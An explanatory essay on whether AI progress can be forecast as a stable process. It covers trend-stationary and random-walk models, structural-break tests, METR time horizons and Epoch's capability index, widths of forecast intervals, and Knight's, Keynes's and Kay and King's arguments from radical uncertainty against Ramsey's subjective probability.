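# Can AI progress be forecast as a stable process? Trends, structural breaks and confidence in AI timelines

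## What it means for AI progress to be a stable process

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a chart that plots some measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates. The forecaster fits a line to the points, extends it and reads off the date at which it reaches a level of interest, such as the ability to do a month of a programmer's work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made a forecast of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The range of dates they calculated did not account for future changes in the trend or for doubt about whether results on their test tasks carry over to real work. They attributed most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

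Extending the trend line is reasonable only if its slope will last. The textbook chapter *Stationary Processes* states that anyone who wants to predict "must assume that something does not vary with time". A straight-line forecast assumes that the rate of change stays constant while the level changes. A forecaster could instead assume that the long-run average of the rate stays constant, or that the relationship between computing power and capability does, and the same data would then give a different range of dates.

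### Four terms for how a series behaves

A stationary process is a random process whose statistical properties do not change over time. For example, if a novelist's habits stay the same, the number of words she writes each day goes up and down, but its average and spread stay the same from month to month. The strict definition requires any stretch of days to have the same joint probability distribution as an equally long stretch at any other date, so a statistician given one month of undated counts could not work out which month they came from.

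The length of her manuscript is a different matter, because it grows. Suppose that she keeps to a schedule of 500 words a day and makes up for every bad day in the weeks that follow. The length is then trend-stationary: it fluctuates around a fixed trend line and returns to it after a shock. In symbols,

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t),

where y(t) is the length on day t, a is the starting level, b is the slope and e(t) is a deviation that is itself stationary. A week lost to flu leaves no trace in the manuscript a few months later.

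Now suppose that she writes 500 words a day on average but never makes up for lost time. Her manuscript follows a random walk with drift, a series that moves by an average step plus a random shock each period:

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + u(t),

where d, the drift, is the average step and u(t) is the shock of that day. Every shock is permanent. The week of flu leaves her 3,500 words behind where she would otherwise have been, and she stays behind.

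Over a few months, a series that follows a fixed trend and a random walk with drift can look alike on a chart, but they call for different forecasts. As Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model*, a fitted trend line passes through the centre of the data and hardly moves when a new observation arrives. The random-walk forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average step for each period ahead, and its margin of error widens much faster with distance. The average step is also hard to estimate. The obvious method subtracts the first value from the last and divides by the number of steps, so it ignores the values in between and depends heavily on where the record begins.

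A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters that generate a series, such as its level or growth rate. For example, the novelist might take a full-time job and write 200 words a day from then on. A large shock to a random walk changes its level but not its drift, whereas a break in the drift changes every later step. A short record can make it hard to tell which has happened. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, methods for estimating that date, and tests that distinguish a series with permanent shocks from a trend line with a break.

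The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of model. A capability that has doubled once a year and is ten doublings below a threshold will reach it in year 10 if the trend continues. If it instead doubles twice in the first year, that result is compatible with three models, which give different dates. If the series is trend-stationary, the extra doubling will fade and the forecast remains year 10. If it is a random walk with drift, the extra doubling lasts, eight doublings remain at one a year, and the forecast moves to year 9. If a break has permanently raised the pace to two doublings a year, the remaining eight take four years and the forecast moves to year 5.

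### Log scales and doubling times

Quantities that grow by multiplication are easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. The slope of that line is the growth rate. If the logarithm of the quantity follows a random walk, the drift corresponds to this slope.

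A growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. It equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate in log units. Nau works through the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, from January 1950 to July 2009. Its natural logarithm rose by about 4 over 714 months, which is 0.56% a month or 6.9% a year and gives a doubling time of a little over ten years. He adds that one can draw a line between any two points in the series. The 1950s would give a fast rate and the 1970s almost none, so an average slope does not by itself show that growth was steady.

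Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. A quantity that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. If a quantity's doubling time keeps shrinking, its graph curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and forecasters call the growth superexponential.

### Three things that "stable" can mean

The level of AI capability is not stationary. A stationary series has the same average at the end of the record as at the beginning. Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person two seconds, and that OpenAI's o3, from 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks that take 110 minutes. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a common scoring rule) have also risen. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field,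 benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best systems score too close to full marks for the test to separate them.

Any stability must therefore be in how the level changes, and people who call AI progress stable may be making any of three claims.

In one sense, AI progress is stable if its growth rate is constant. The logarithm of capability then follows a straight line over time, with only temporary departures due to measurement error or chance, which makes it trend-stationary. Extrapolating a straight line on a log-scale chart assumes this kind of stability, and a lasting change in slope would refute that assumption.

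A weaker claim is that the growth rate varies around a fixed average. The growth rate is then a stationary process, and in the simplest case progress follows a random walk with drift. A fast year need not be offset by a slow one later. The forecaster can still use the long-run average, though with a wider range of dates. Only a change in the average would refute this claim, and on a short record such a change is hard to distinguish from a few fast years. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in their separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because it was based on only seven leading models.

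The remaining claim is that the causal relation between inputs, such as computing power and researchers, and results stays constant even if the inputs change. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of computing power yields half a doubling of capability. If developers quadruple their computing power each year, capability doubles each year. If they can later afford only to double it each year, capability takes two years to double. This slowdown would look like a structural break on a chart of capability alone, but modelling the inputs would show that the relation had held and computing power had grown more slowly.

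The capability line can also stay straight while the relation between computing power and capability changes. Each doubling of computing power might bring a smaller gain than the one before, while developers pay for doublings more and more often. The two changes could cancel out for as long as the money lasted. The shape of the line alone therefore doesn't prove whether the relation is fixed or has changed.

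Kwa and colleagues name several forces that could alter their trend, either by changing the inputs to AI progress or by changing the relation between inputs and capability. A slowdown in the growth of computing power is a change of input. Training that makes models better at acting on their own could change the relation, because a given amount of computing power would produce a different amount of capability, unless the forecaster's model also counts the research effort behind the new method as an input. If AI systems take over AI research, their results feed back into the inputs, and growth can then speed up even though the relation stays fixed.

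### What the charts measure

A claim about growth is always a claim about some particular measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI system on the tasks and fits a curve of the form

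probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can run without help. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system has an even chance of success on each two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

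Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the value for any one model, because a task set that happens to be easy raises the estimates for all models together. On a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but it does change the forecast date. If all the horizons were ten times too long, the true line would reach any given threshold 3.3 doubling times later than forecast.

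The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, computed from many benchmarks; Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles METR's:

expected score = σ(α·(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch AI infers C, D and α together from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's calculation does not use release dates, so it does not assume a trend over time. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

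Steady progress on the ECI means gaining a constant number of points per year, without taking a logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, so a straight line on the ECI meant roughly the same thing as a constant doubling time for the horizon. However, equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals. This objection has force because a line that is straight on one scale can bend on another, so "constant growth" is meaningful only once the scale is settled.

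Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, and it matters most to the claim about a fixed relation. Output per person is the value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. AI affects it only once people and firms put AI to productive use, so its trend can continue for some time after the trend in capability has changed.

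### Timelines and their targets

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. A complete timeline gives a probability for every period and can reserve some probability for the event never happening. Forecasters need a target as well as a trend to turn a chart into a timeline, and they use several different targets.

General AI usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though some definitions are stricter than others. An automated coder is, roughly, a system that can take over the programming work of an AI developer. Other timelines are for an economic event, such as output per person growing at several times its usual rate. An automated coder could exist years before general AI if programming is unusually easy to automate, and either could exist before the growth statistics changed.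 Kwa and colleagues make a similar distinction. They forecast when AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a narrower achievement than outperforming most knowledgeable people who have a month to do a task of any kind.

The effect of a forecast's wording can be measured in doublings. If a forecaster asks for 80% reliability instead of 50%, the measured horizons in that paper are four to six times shorter, which puts the same threshold two to two and a half doublings further away. The type of work matters more. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight than on software tasks. At equal rates of growth, that is a delay of between five and seven doublings. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, but METR's task set is too small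 to measure horizons at the highest levels of reliability.

Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, unlike METR's tasks. As the same author points out, it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a system could replace an employee with no supervision or only with a manager's usual feedback.

Even with a fixed target, a forecast can depend mostly on the assumption about future growth. The forecasting group AI Futures has a model of when the first automated coder will arrive. One of its parameters sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. A METR author notes that there is little data on this parameter, and that varying it can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

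## How structural breaks make forecasts fail

Econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, has formulas for how large a forecast error to expect under each assumption about future growth, and a theory of what happens when the assumption fails.

### How the error grows with distance

Suppose that a forecaster has T yearly observations of the logarithm of some quantity and wants to know its value h years after the last one. If the series is trend-stationary, the forecaster fits a line to the points and extends it. The variance of the forecast error, which is its average square, is

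s²·(1 + 1/T + distance²/Sxx).

Here s is the standard deviation of the points around the line, distance is the gap between the forecast date and the average date of the observations, and Sxx is the sum of the squared gaps between each observation's date and that average. The 1 allows for the new point's departure from the line. The other two terms allow for errors in the line's estimated height and slope, and a slope error shifts the forecast more the further the line extends.

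If the series is a random walk with drift, the forecaster estimates the drift as the average of T past steps and adds it h times to the latest value. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a paper on forecasting the costs of technologies, splits the resulting error into two parts. The h shocks still to come pile up and contribute h·s², where s is now the typical size of one year's shock. The estimated drift is also wrong by an amount with variance s²/T. The forecast repeats that mistake at every step, so its contribution to the variance grows with the square of h. The total is

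s²·(h + h²/T).

The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* gives the same result as a standard deviation, s·√(h(1 + h/T)).

With T = 10, h = 10 and s = 0.3 in natural-log units, year 20 is 14.5 years from the midpoint of years 1 to 10 (5.5), and Sxx is 82.5. The fitted line's forecast variance is then 0.09 × 3.65, or 0.33, and its standard deviation is 0.57. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which is 1.12 log units, or a factor of about 3 (1.6 doublings). For the random walk, the variance is 0.09 × 20, or 1.8, so the range extends by a factor of about 14 (3.8 doublings) either way.

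| Assumption about the series | 95% range, as a factor either way |
|---|---|
| Fixed trend line | 3 |
| Random walk, drift known exactly | 6 |
| Random walk, drift estimated from ten steps | 14 |
| The same, and the drift itself wanders | 26 |
| Random walk, drift estimated, half of each shock recurs the next year | 30 |

Published forecast ranges are often too narrow even when the forecaster has picked the right model. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), the standard time series methods usually account only for random errors, not for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. In the example, leaving out that uncertainty reduces the factor from 14 to 6.

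The row with the wandering drift assumes the drift changes each year by a random amount with standard deviation q. A change in the first year affects all h steps, a change in the second affects h − 1 of them, and so on. Together, these changes add a variance of q²·h(h+1)(2h+1)/6, which is roughly q²h³/3. The table uses q = 0.05, only a sixth the size of the yearly shocks. When the drift has been moving, the average of past steps is also a poorer guide to the current drift, but the table leaves this out. *Fitting State-space Model for Long-term Prediction of the Log-likelihood* (2022) compares the two kinds of model on a record of maximum temperatures. The error variance rose faster with distance in the model whose slope could wander, and the simpler model predicted slightly better.

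The last row comes from a variant in the 2015 paper in which part of each shock carries over into the next year. The paper also checks its formulas against historical data for many technologies.

The answer ranges from 3 to 30 depending on the assumption, and ten data points can seldom show which assumption is right. A line fitted to a random walk runs through the middle of the points wherever they have wandered, so the points stay close to it. On average, ten points of a random walk with shocks of 0.3 scatter around their fitted line with a standard deviation of about 0.27, compared with about 0.30 for ten points of a trend-stationary series with s = 0.3.

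The order of the steps gives some evidence about whether progress follows a fixed trend or a random walk. If departures from a fixed trend are independent, a smaller step or a step down tends to follow a large step up, and the correlation between consecutive steps is −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk. But with only nine steps, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about a third, so the two cases are only one and a half standard errors apart. If departures from the trend take several years to fade, the difference is even smaller.

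### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

All the ranges in the table assume no structural break occurs. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for ten years, and then its doubling time lengthens to two years. A forecaster who expected ten more doublings in the next decade would see only five, so the forecast would be too high by a factor of 32, which is outside every range in the table.

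In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than the forecaster expected. Traditional theory assumes that the model represents the process well and that the structure of the economy stays much the same over the forecast period. Under those assumptions, the model that best fits the past is the natural choice, and forecast failure should not happen. Castle, Clements and Hendry start from the weaker assumptions that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly.

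Forecasts from a wrong model don't always fail. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) divide forecast error into seven sources and check whether each averages out to zero. Consider again the novelist who writes 500 words a day on average. A forecaster predicts each day's count from that average plus an adjustment for how well she slept, but doesn't know that the weather also affects her. The forecasts are less precise than they could be, but they are too high about as often as too low, because the 500-word average already reflects the usual mix of weather. The errors also stay the same size as in the past, so the forecaster knows what size to expect.

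Now suppose that sleep starts to matter twice as much to her. The errors get bigger, but they still have no consistent direction as long as she sleeps as well on average as before. If she instead takes a full-time job and her average falls to 200 words, the forecasts are 300 words too high on average, and they stay too high until the forecaster changes the average. Clements and Hendry call this a location shift. In symbols, Castle and colleagues write the process as

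y(t) = θ + β·(z(t−1) − κ) + e(t),

where θ is the average of y, z is some influence on it and κ is the average of z. If θ changes to θ*, the mean forecast error becomes θ* − θ. A change in β leaves the mean error at zero and only raises the variance. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, reach a similar result for models that predict a series from its own past. Their forecasts remain unbiased after a break in the coefficients or in the size of the shocks, provided that the long-run average has not moved.

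A shift in a growth rate is also a location shift, because the growth rate is the average step of the series. It causes the same error every year in forecasts of the next year's growth. In forecasts of the level, those errors add up, so a change in doubling time can put a forecast off by a factor of 32 after ten years.

Even a model that fits the past perfectly can fail after a structural break. Castle and colleagues consider a researcher who has found the exact process that generated the data, including every parameter. If the average then shifts, her forecasts miss in the same direction period after period. Many economic models are especially vulnerable because they contain a long-run equilibrium and predict a return to it. When the equilibrium moves, they keep predicting a return to the old one.

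They used the 2008 recession as a test, estimating a set of models on British data from 1958 to 2007 and then forecasting annual output growth one quarter ahead, from early 2008 to mid-2011. One model was a vector autoregression, which predicts growth, inflation and interest rates from their own recent values. It forecast growth 1.2 percentage points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 2.0 points. A version that also accounted for earlier breaks and outliers in the data did worse, with an average miss of 1.9 points and a typical error of 2.6.

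Unemployment in the same recession was easy to forecast with the right model. When output fell by 2% in 1991–92, unemployment rose from 7% to 10%, but when output fell by 6% in 2008–09, unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. A model that predicted unemployment from growth alone therefore forecast too large a rise. A model that used the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate did far better, because it accounted for the Bank of England's deep cuts in interest rates. Clements and Hendry conclude that whether a change causes a break depends on the model as well as the process, since an equation that already includes whatever changed doesn't break.

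### When a break looks like a random walk

Breaks also make it hard to tell a fixed trend from a random walk. The standard tests for a "unit root", the property that makes the shocks in a random walk permanent, check whether a series returns to its trend line. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, and the analyst ignores the break, these tests cannot reject the random walk, however long the record is.

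Suppose a series stays close to a steep line for twenty years and then to a shallower one for the next twenty. A single line fitted to all forty years passes below the points in the middle and above them at both ends. The series therefore seems to leave its trend for a decade or more at a time, as a random walk would, even though it always stayed close to the two lines that generated it.

Perron then allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash in a well-known set of American economic series, and for a change in slope after the 1973 oil shock in post-war output. With these breaks included, he rejected the random walk hypothesis for most of the series. On his account, the effects of ordinary recessions and booms faded, and only those of the crash and the oil shock lasted.

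If the series is trend-stationary with a break, the narrow formula applies for as long as the new trend lasts. But two lasting shocks in the record are a reason to expect another at some point, and the narrow formula doesn't allow for one. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, also objected to how Perron chose his break dates. He treated 1929 and 1973 as if they had been chosen independently of the data, but economists knew of both dates because they had seen the data change then.

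### Tests for a break

The simplest test for a break needs a date that the analyst knew beforehand, such as the start of a war. The economist Gregory Chow proposed it in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole record and two separate lines to the periods before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared residuals (the squared distances between the points and the lines):

F = [(R − R₁ − R₂)/k] / [(R₁ + R₂)/(T − 2k)].

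R is the sum for the single line, R₁ and R₂ are the sums for the separate lines, and k is the number of parameters per line, which is two. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. With ten points, splitting the line removes a quarter of the sum of squared residuals on average by chance alone. F must exceed 5.14 to reject a single line at the 5% level, so the two lines must remove about 63% of the sum, which only a large break will do in such a short record.

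Analysts usually notice a kink in a chart and then test for a break at that date. The 5% threshold is then too lenient, because the analyst has in effect looked at every date and picked the most striking one. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance for a chart is lower than for ten independent tests, but still well above 5%.

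Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, showed how to correct for searching for the break date. The analyst calculates the test statistic at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a threshold derived for that maximum. The usual statistical tables don't apply because a break date has no meaning if no break occurred. For a change in one parameter, with a search over the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to nearly 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For a given number of segments, they choose the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals, then test whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would.

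These tests are weakest at detecting recent breaks, which matter most to forecasters. The search has to leave out the ends of the record, including the latest observations, because a segment with very few points can't support its own trend line. In a record of ten points, 15% at each end is one and a half points. Castle and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can't tell from one new data point whether it reflects a break or a measurement error. The forecast should follow a real break, but an error should be discounted. The same difficulties apply to the separate trend that METR fitted to seven models from 2024 and 2025.

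A forecaster can also watch for breaks in the forecast errors. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes a test by Giacomini and Rossi that compares a model's average loss on the data used to fit it with its average loss on later data. A significant rise counts as a forecast breakdown. This doesn't always mean that the forecaster should drop the model, because losses also rise when the shocks get larger and the relation stays the same. The test is also partly circular, because the analyst needs some idea of when the series was stable to choose where the fitting period ends. According to Clements and Hendry, the breaks that harm forecasts most are also the easiest to detect, though only after they have happened.

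### Remedies and what they cost

After a break, keeping some of the data from before it can make a forecast more accurate. Discarding all of it removes the bias from the old regime but leaves fewer points to estimate from. Suppose that a forecaster has ten yearly steps, with shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the drift rose by 0.2 three years ago, equivalent to the doubling time falling from twelve months to a little over nine. The average of the last three steps is unbiased, with a mean squared error of 0.030. The average of all ten is biased downward by 0.14, but its mean squared error is slightly smaller, at 0.029. The average of the last five, which includes two steps from before the break, has the smallest error of the three, at 0.024.

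Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that keeping some data from before a break can be optimal. The best window depends on the size and date of the break, and forecasters rarely know either. In an earlier paper, *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, they proposed testing for instability by working backwards from the latest data. In the example, if drift had risen by 0.3 instead of 0.2, using the full record would be clearly worse than using only the last three steps. A forecaster couldn't reliably tell from ten noisy points which rise had occurred.

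*SynForecast* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a controlled experiment. It tests forecasts of the last 18 months of 300 artificial monthly series per panel, and of a copy of each series with one sudden shift in level. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations was badly affected by shifts within that window but almost unaffected by earlier ones. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six months back, but when the shift was six months back, it lost far less than the other methods.

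Other remedies keep the model but correct it with the latest data. In intercept correction, the forecaster adds the model's most recent error to its next forecast. If a model predicted 500 words and the novelist wrote 200, the forecaster subtracts 300 from tomorrow's forecast. In differencing, the forecaster removes the long-run averages from the equation and works from the latest changes. The simplest version in Clements and Hendry predicts that next period's growth will equal this period's. This works after a break because the latest growth figure already contains the effects of everything that changed, including influences the forecaster has never thought of. Castle and colleagues show that one form of differencing is the same as an intercept correction.

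In their British forecasts, differencing the failed vector autoregression while keeping the same parameter estimates cut its typical error from 2.0 points to 1.1 and nearly eliminated the bias. But when they forecast unemployment for 2009 to 2014, a period without a location shift, intercept correction raised the typical error of the best model from 0.8 points to 1.1. They compare these devices to insurance, which charges a premium every period and pays out only after a break. The devices add error because the latest observation contains its own random shock, which the forecaster carries into the next forecast.

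If the break comes after the forecaster has published, the corrected forecast is as biased as the uncorrected one. Clements and Hendry concede that their differencing device "does not really 'forecast'" and only tracks outcomes closely after the event. These corrections also add uncertainty that grows steeply with the forecast horizon, a serious drawback when forecasting AI a decade ahead. Estimating drift from the latest step alone is equivalent to setting T = 1 in the random-walk formula. With s = 0.3 and h = 10, the 95% range becomes a factor of nearly 500 either way. These devices suit a central bank that revises its forecast every quarter much better than someone who has to predict a date.

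It would be better to foresee the break. Castle and colleagues say this requires that the break be predictable, that relevant information exist and be available in time, and that the model already use it. The forecaster also needs a workable way to select the model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. Castle and colleagues suggest that the relevant information may lie outside ordinary economic data, such as in new laws, wars or natural disasters.

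### The Lucas critique

A change in policy can cause a structural break. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the equations in economic models summarise decisions people make with the current policy in mind. If the policy changes, people decide differently, and the equations change too.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical relation in which low unemployment went with high inflation. The relation held while people expected stable prices, and it seemed to let governments lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Castle and colleagues also found repeated shifts in British growth between the 1950s and 2011, many of which coincided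 with major policy changes that people had not anticipated.

In a passage quoted by Wikipedia, Lucas calls this problem "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies. Extrapolating a trend can therefore give accurate forecasts for years while policy stays the same, and still give the wrong answer about what a new policy would do.

The critique applies to AI trends to the extent that they depend on decisions. How much computing power developers buy depends on what they expect to earn, what their competitors do and what governments allow. How much capability a given amount of computing power yields is more of a technical matter and should be less sensitive to policy. A forecaster can't use the slope of past progress to work out how long a limit on computing power would delay some capability, because developers chose their spending and research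 methods without that limit.

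## The argument from radical uncertainty, and the replies

A forecaster who wants to allow for structural breaks has to estimate how likely they are. Some economists argue that for many questions about the future, no such estimate can have a sound basis. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, call this radical uncertainty. On their view, nobody could work out the right margin of error for a forecast that puts a date on an AI development, so simply widening the margin would not solve the problem.

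### Knight and Keynes

The distinction comes from *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, in which Knight (1921) wanted to explain why some firms earn more than their costs when competition should push prices down to costs. Measurable risks can't explain these profits. A factory owner who knows how often similar buildings burn down can insure against fire, and the premium becomes an ordinary cost.

Knight separated three grounds for a probability. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six from a die's equally likely faces. An insurer has to estimate the chance of a fire by counting how often similar buildings have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the situation is too unlike any other for past cases to be counted. Knight reserved "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the rest.

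He conceded that the difference is one of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and every decision resembles others in some way. He also accepted that business people estimate the chance that their own judgement is right, and act on it. But he thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat that estimate as an objective probability. Even the insurer has to assume that unmeasured causes will keep varying without a pattern, because past proportions are a guide only if they do.

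Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to draw a similar distinction. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately so. His examples of true uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and "the obsolescence of a new invention". He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, because he saw no scientific basis for calculating their probabilities.

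People have to act anyway, and Keynes described the conventions they rely on. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience justifies, assume that current prices reflect a correct view of the future, and copy the majority. AI forecasters do something similar when they extend the latest trend, consult the share prices of AI companies or survey experts. Keynes warned that views with such a flimsy basis can change suddenly and violently, so agreement among forecasters on a date is weak evidence that AI progress is a stable process.

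Scholars disagree about how absolute Keynes meant his claims about uncertainty to be. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as holding that uncertainty comes in degrees and that people can still establish grounds for belief by weighing several strands of reasoning. Joan Robinson, George Shackle and Paul Davidson read the 1937 article as a major change of emphasis. Brady (2019) rejects that reading and finds the same account of uncertainty in Keynes's earlier books.

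### Why the past may not reveal the odds

Shackle, an English economist, argued that some decisions destroy the conditions in which people made them. A firm that stakes its existence on a new product can't run the experiment again, so it can learn little from the success rate of such gambles. He proposed ranking outcomes by how much each would surprise the decision-maker. Several rival outcomes can all be unsurprising, whereas their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

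The American economist Paul Davidson put the argument in statistical terms. A process is ergodic if the average over one long record approaches the average across all the histories the process could have produced. Fair coin tosses are ergodic because about half of them come up heads in any long record. Suppose instead that half the coins in a bag always land heads and the other half always land tails, and someone draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. This process is stationary because, before the draw, the chance of heads is one half on every toss. But it isn't ergodic, because any single record is all heads or all tails, and nobody could learn from it that the chance was one half.

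The world has only one economic history, and if economies are non-ergodic, even a complete record of it would not be enough to infer the probabilities of what comes next. Flassbeck Economics reports that Davidson considered non-ergodicity the dividing line between Keynesian and orthodox economics.

But a non-ergodic process can still allow probability forecasts. In the bag example, one toss is enough to predict all the later ones. The novelist's manuscript is also non-ergodic when its length follows a random walk with drift, because the length never settles around an average. A forecaster can still give odds on its length next month because the daily steps are stationary. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the stronger claim that nothing about the economy, including growth rates and the relation between inputs and results, stays stable enough to forecast from.

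Kay and King's 2020 book uses stationarity as the test of whether probabilities apply. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), a summary of the book's argument, Kay accepts probabilities where outcomes are known to come from "some stationary or ergodic process", as with card games and motor accidents. He thinks only a minority of the cases to which people now apply probability models are of this kind. A review of the book, Advisor Perspectives' *Living in a World of Radical Uncertainty* (2020), gives the example of the credit rating agency Moody's. Before the 2008 crisis, Moody's used low historical default rates to predict what share of 1,000 borrowers would repay their mortgages, and implicitly assumed that the process was stationary.

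Kay's other main example is weaker. He and King had written before Covid-19 that the world should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but he says it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. That question is about one city and one month, whereas there is at least some data for estimating how many pandemics to expect in a century. King says that people knew a pandemic was "possible, even likely", which is a rough probability without a number.

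Kay recommends replacing probabilities with a "reference narrative", a realistic account of how things will go. The planner then looks for events that could derail it and chooses a plan that would still work if they happened. Scenario exercises, such as the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, are close to this approach.

### The argument in steps

Applied to technology, the argument runs as follows.

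1. A probability is well founded only if it comes from a set of equally likely cases or from a record of similar cases produced by a process that still works in the same way.
2. The future of a technology does not divide into equally likely cases.
3. The process that produces new technologies changes in ways that nobody can list in advance, so past cases are not similar enough to future ones.
4. Therefore no probability for a distant technological event is well founded.

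The argument depends mainly on its third premise. The first two are equally true of house fires, which insurers price routinely. Like Paul Davidson's conclusion, the third premise requires growth rates and the relation between inputs and results to be unstable. It also requires that breaks in them follow no pattern. The Moody's case shows that people sometimes wrongly assume stability, but it can't show that every process is unstable, so the premise needs separate evidence for each technology.

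### Choices imply probabilities

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge colleague of Keynes, denied the first premise. He held that a probability is a degree of belief, revealed by the odds at which a person would bet, and needs no record of similar cases. Suppose someone would pay £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if AI reaches some threshold by 2040, and £55 for one that pays £100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects £115 and pays out £100 whatever happens. A person can avoid such a "Dutch book" only if her beliefs obey the rules of probability. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived personal probabilities from rules for consistent choice.

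The argument also applies outside betting. A company might have to decide whether to spend £10 million on a power connection that will be worth £100 million if demand for AI keeps growing and nothing otherwise. Even if it says it doesn't know how likely growth is, it must still either build or decline. If it cares only about the average return, it acts as if the chance of growth were above 10% when it builds and lower when it declines.

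Kay replies that "rational people do not bet on most things", partly because whoever offers the bet probably knows more. That is a reason to refuse a bookmaker's bet, but it doesn't apply to the decision about the power connection, where waiting is also a choice. Keynes had already accepted that the need to act makes people behave as if they had calculated the odds.

Ramsey and Savage don't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of passing the threshold and one who gives it 95% can both be perfectly consistent. The company's decision reveals only whether it puts the chance above or below 10%, not whether that belief is accurate.

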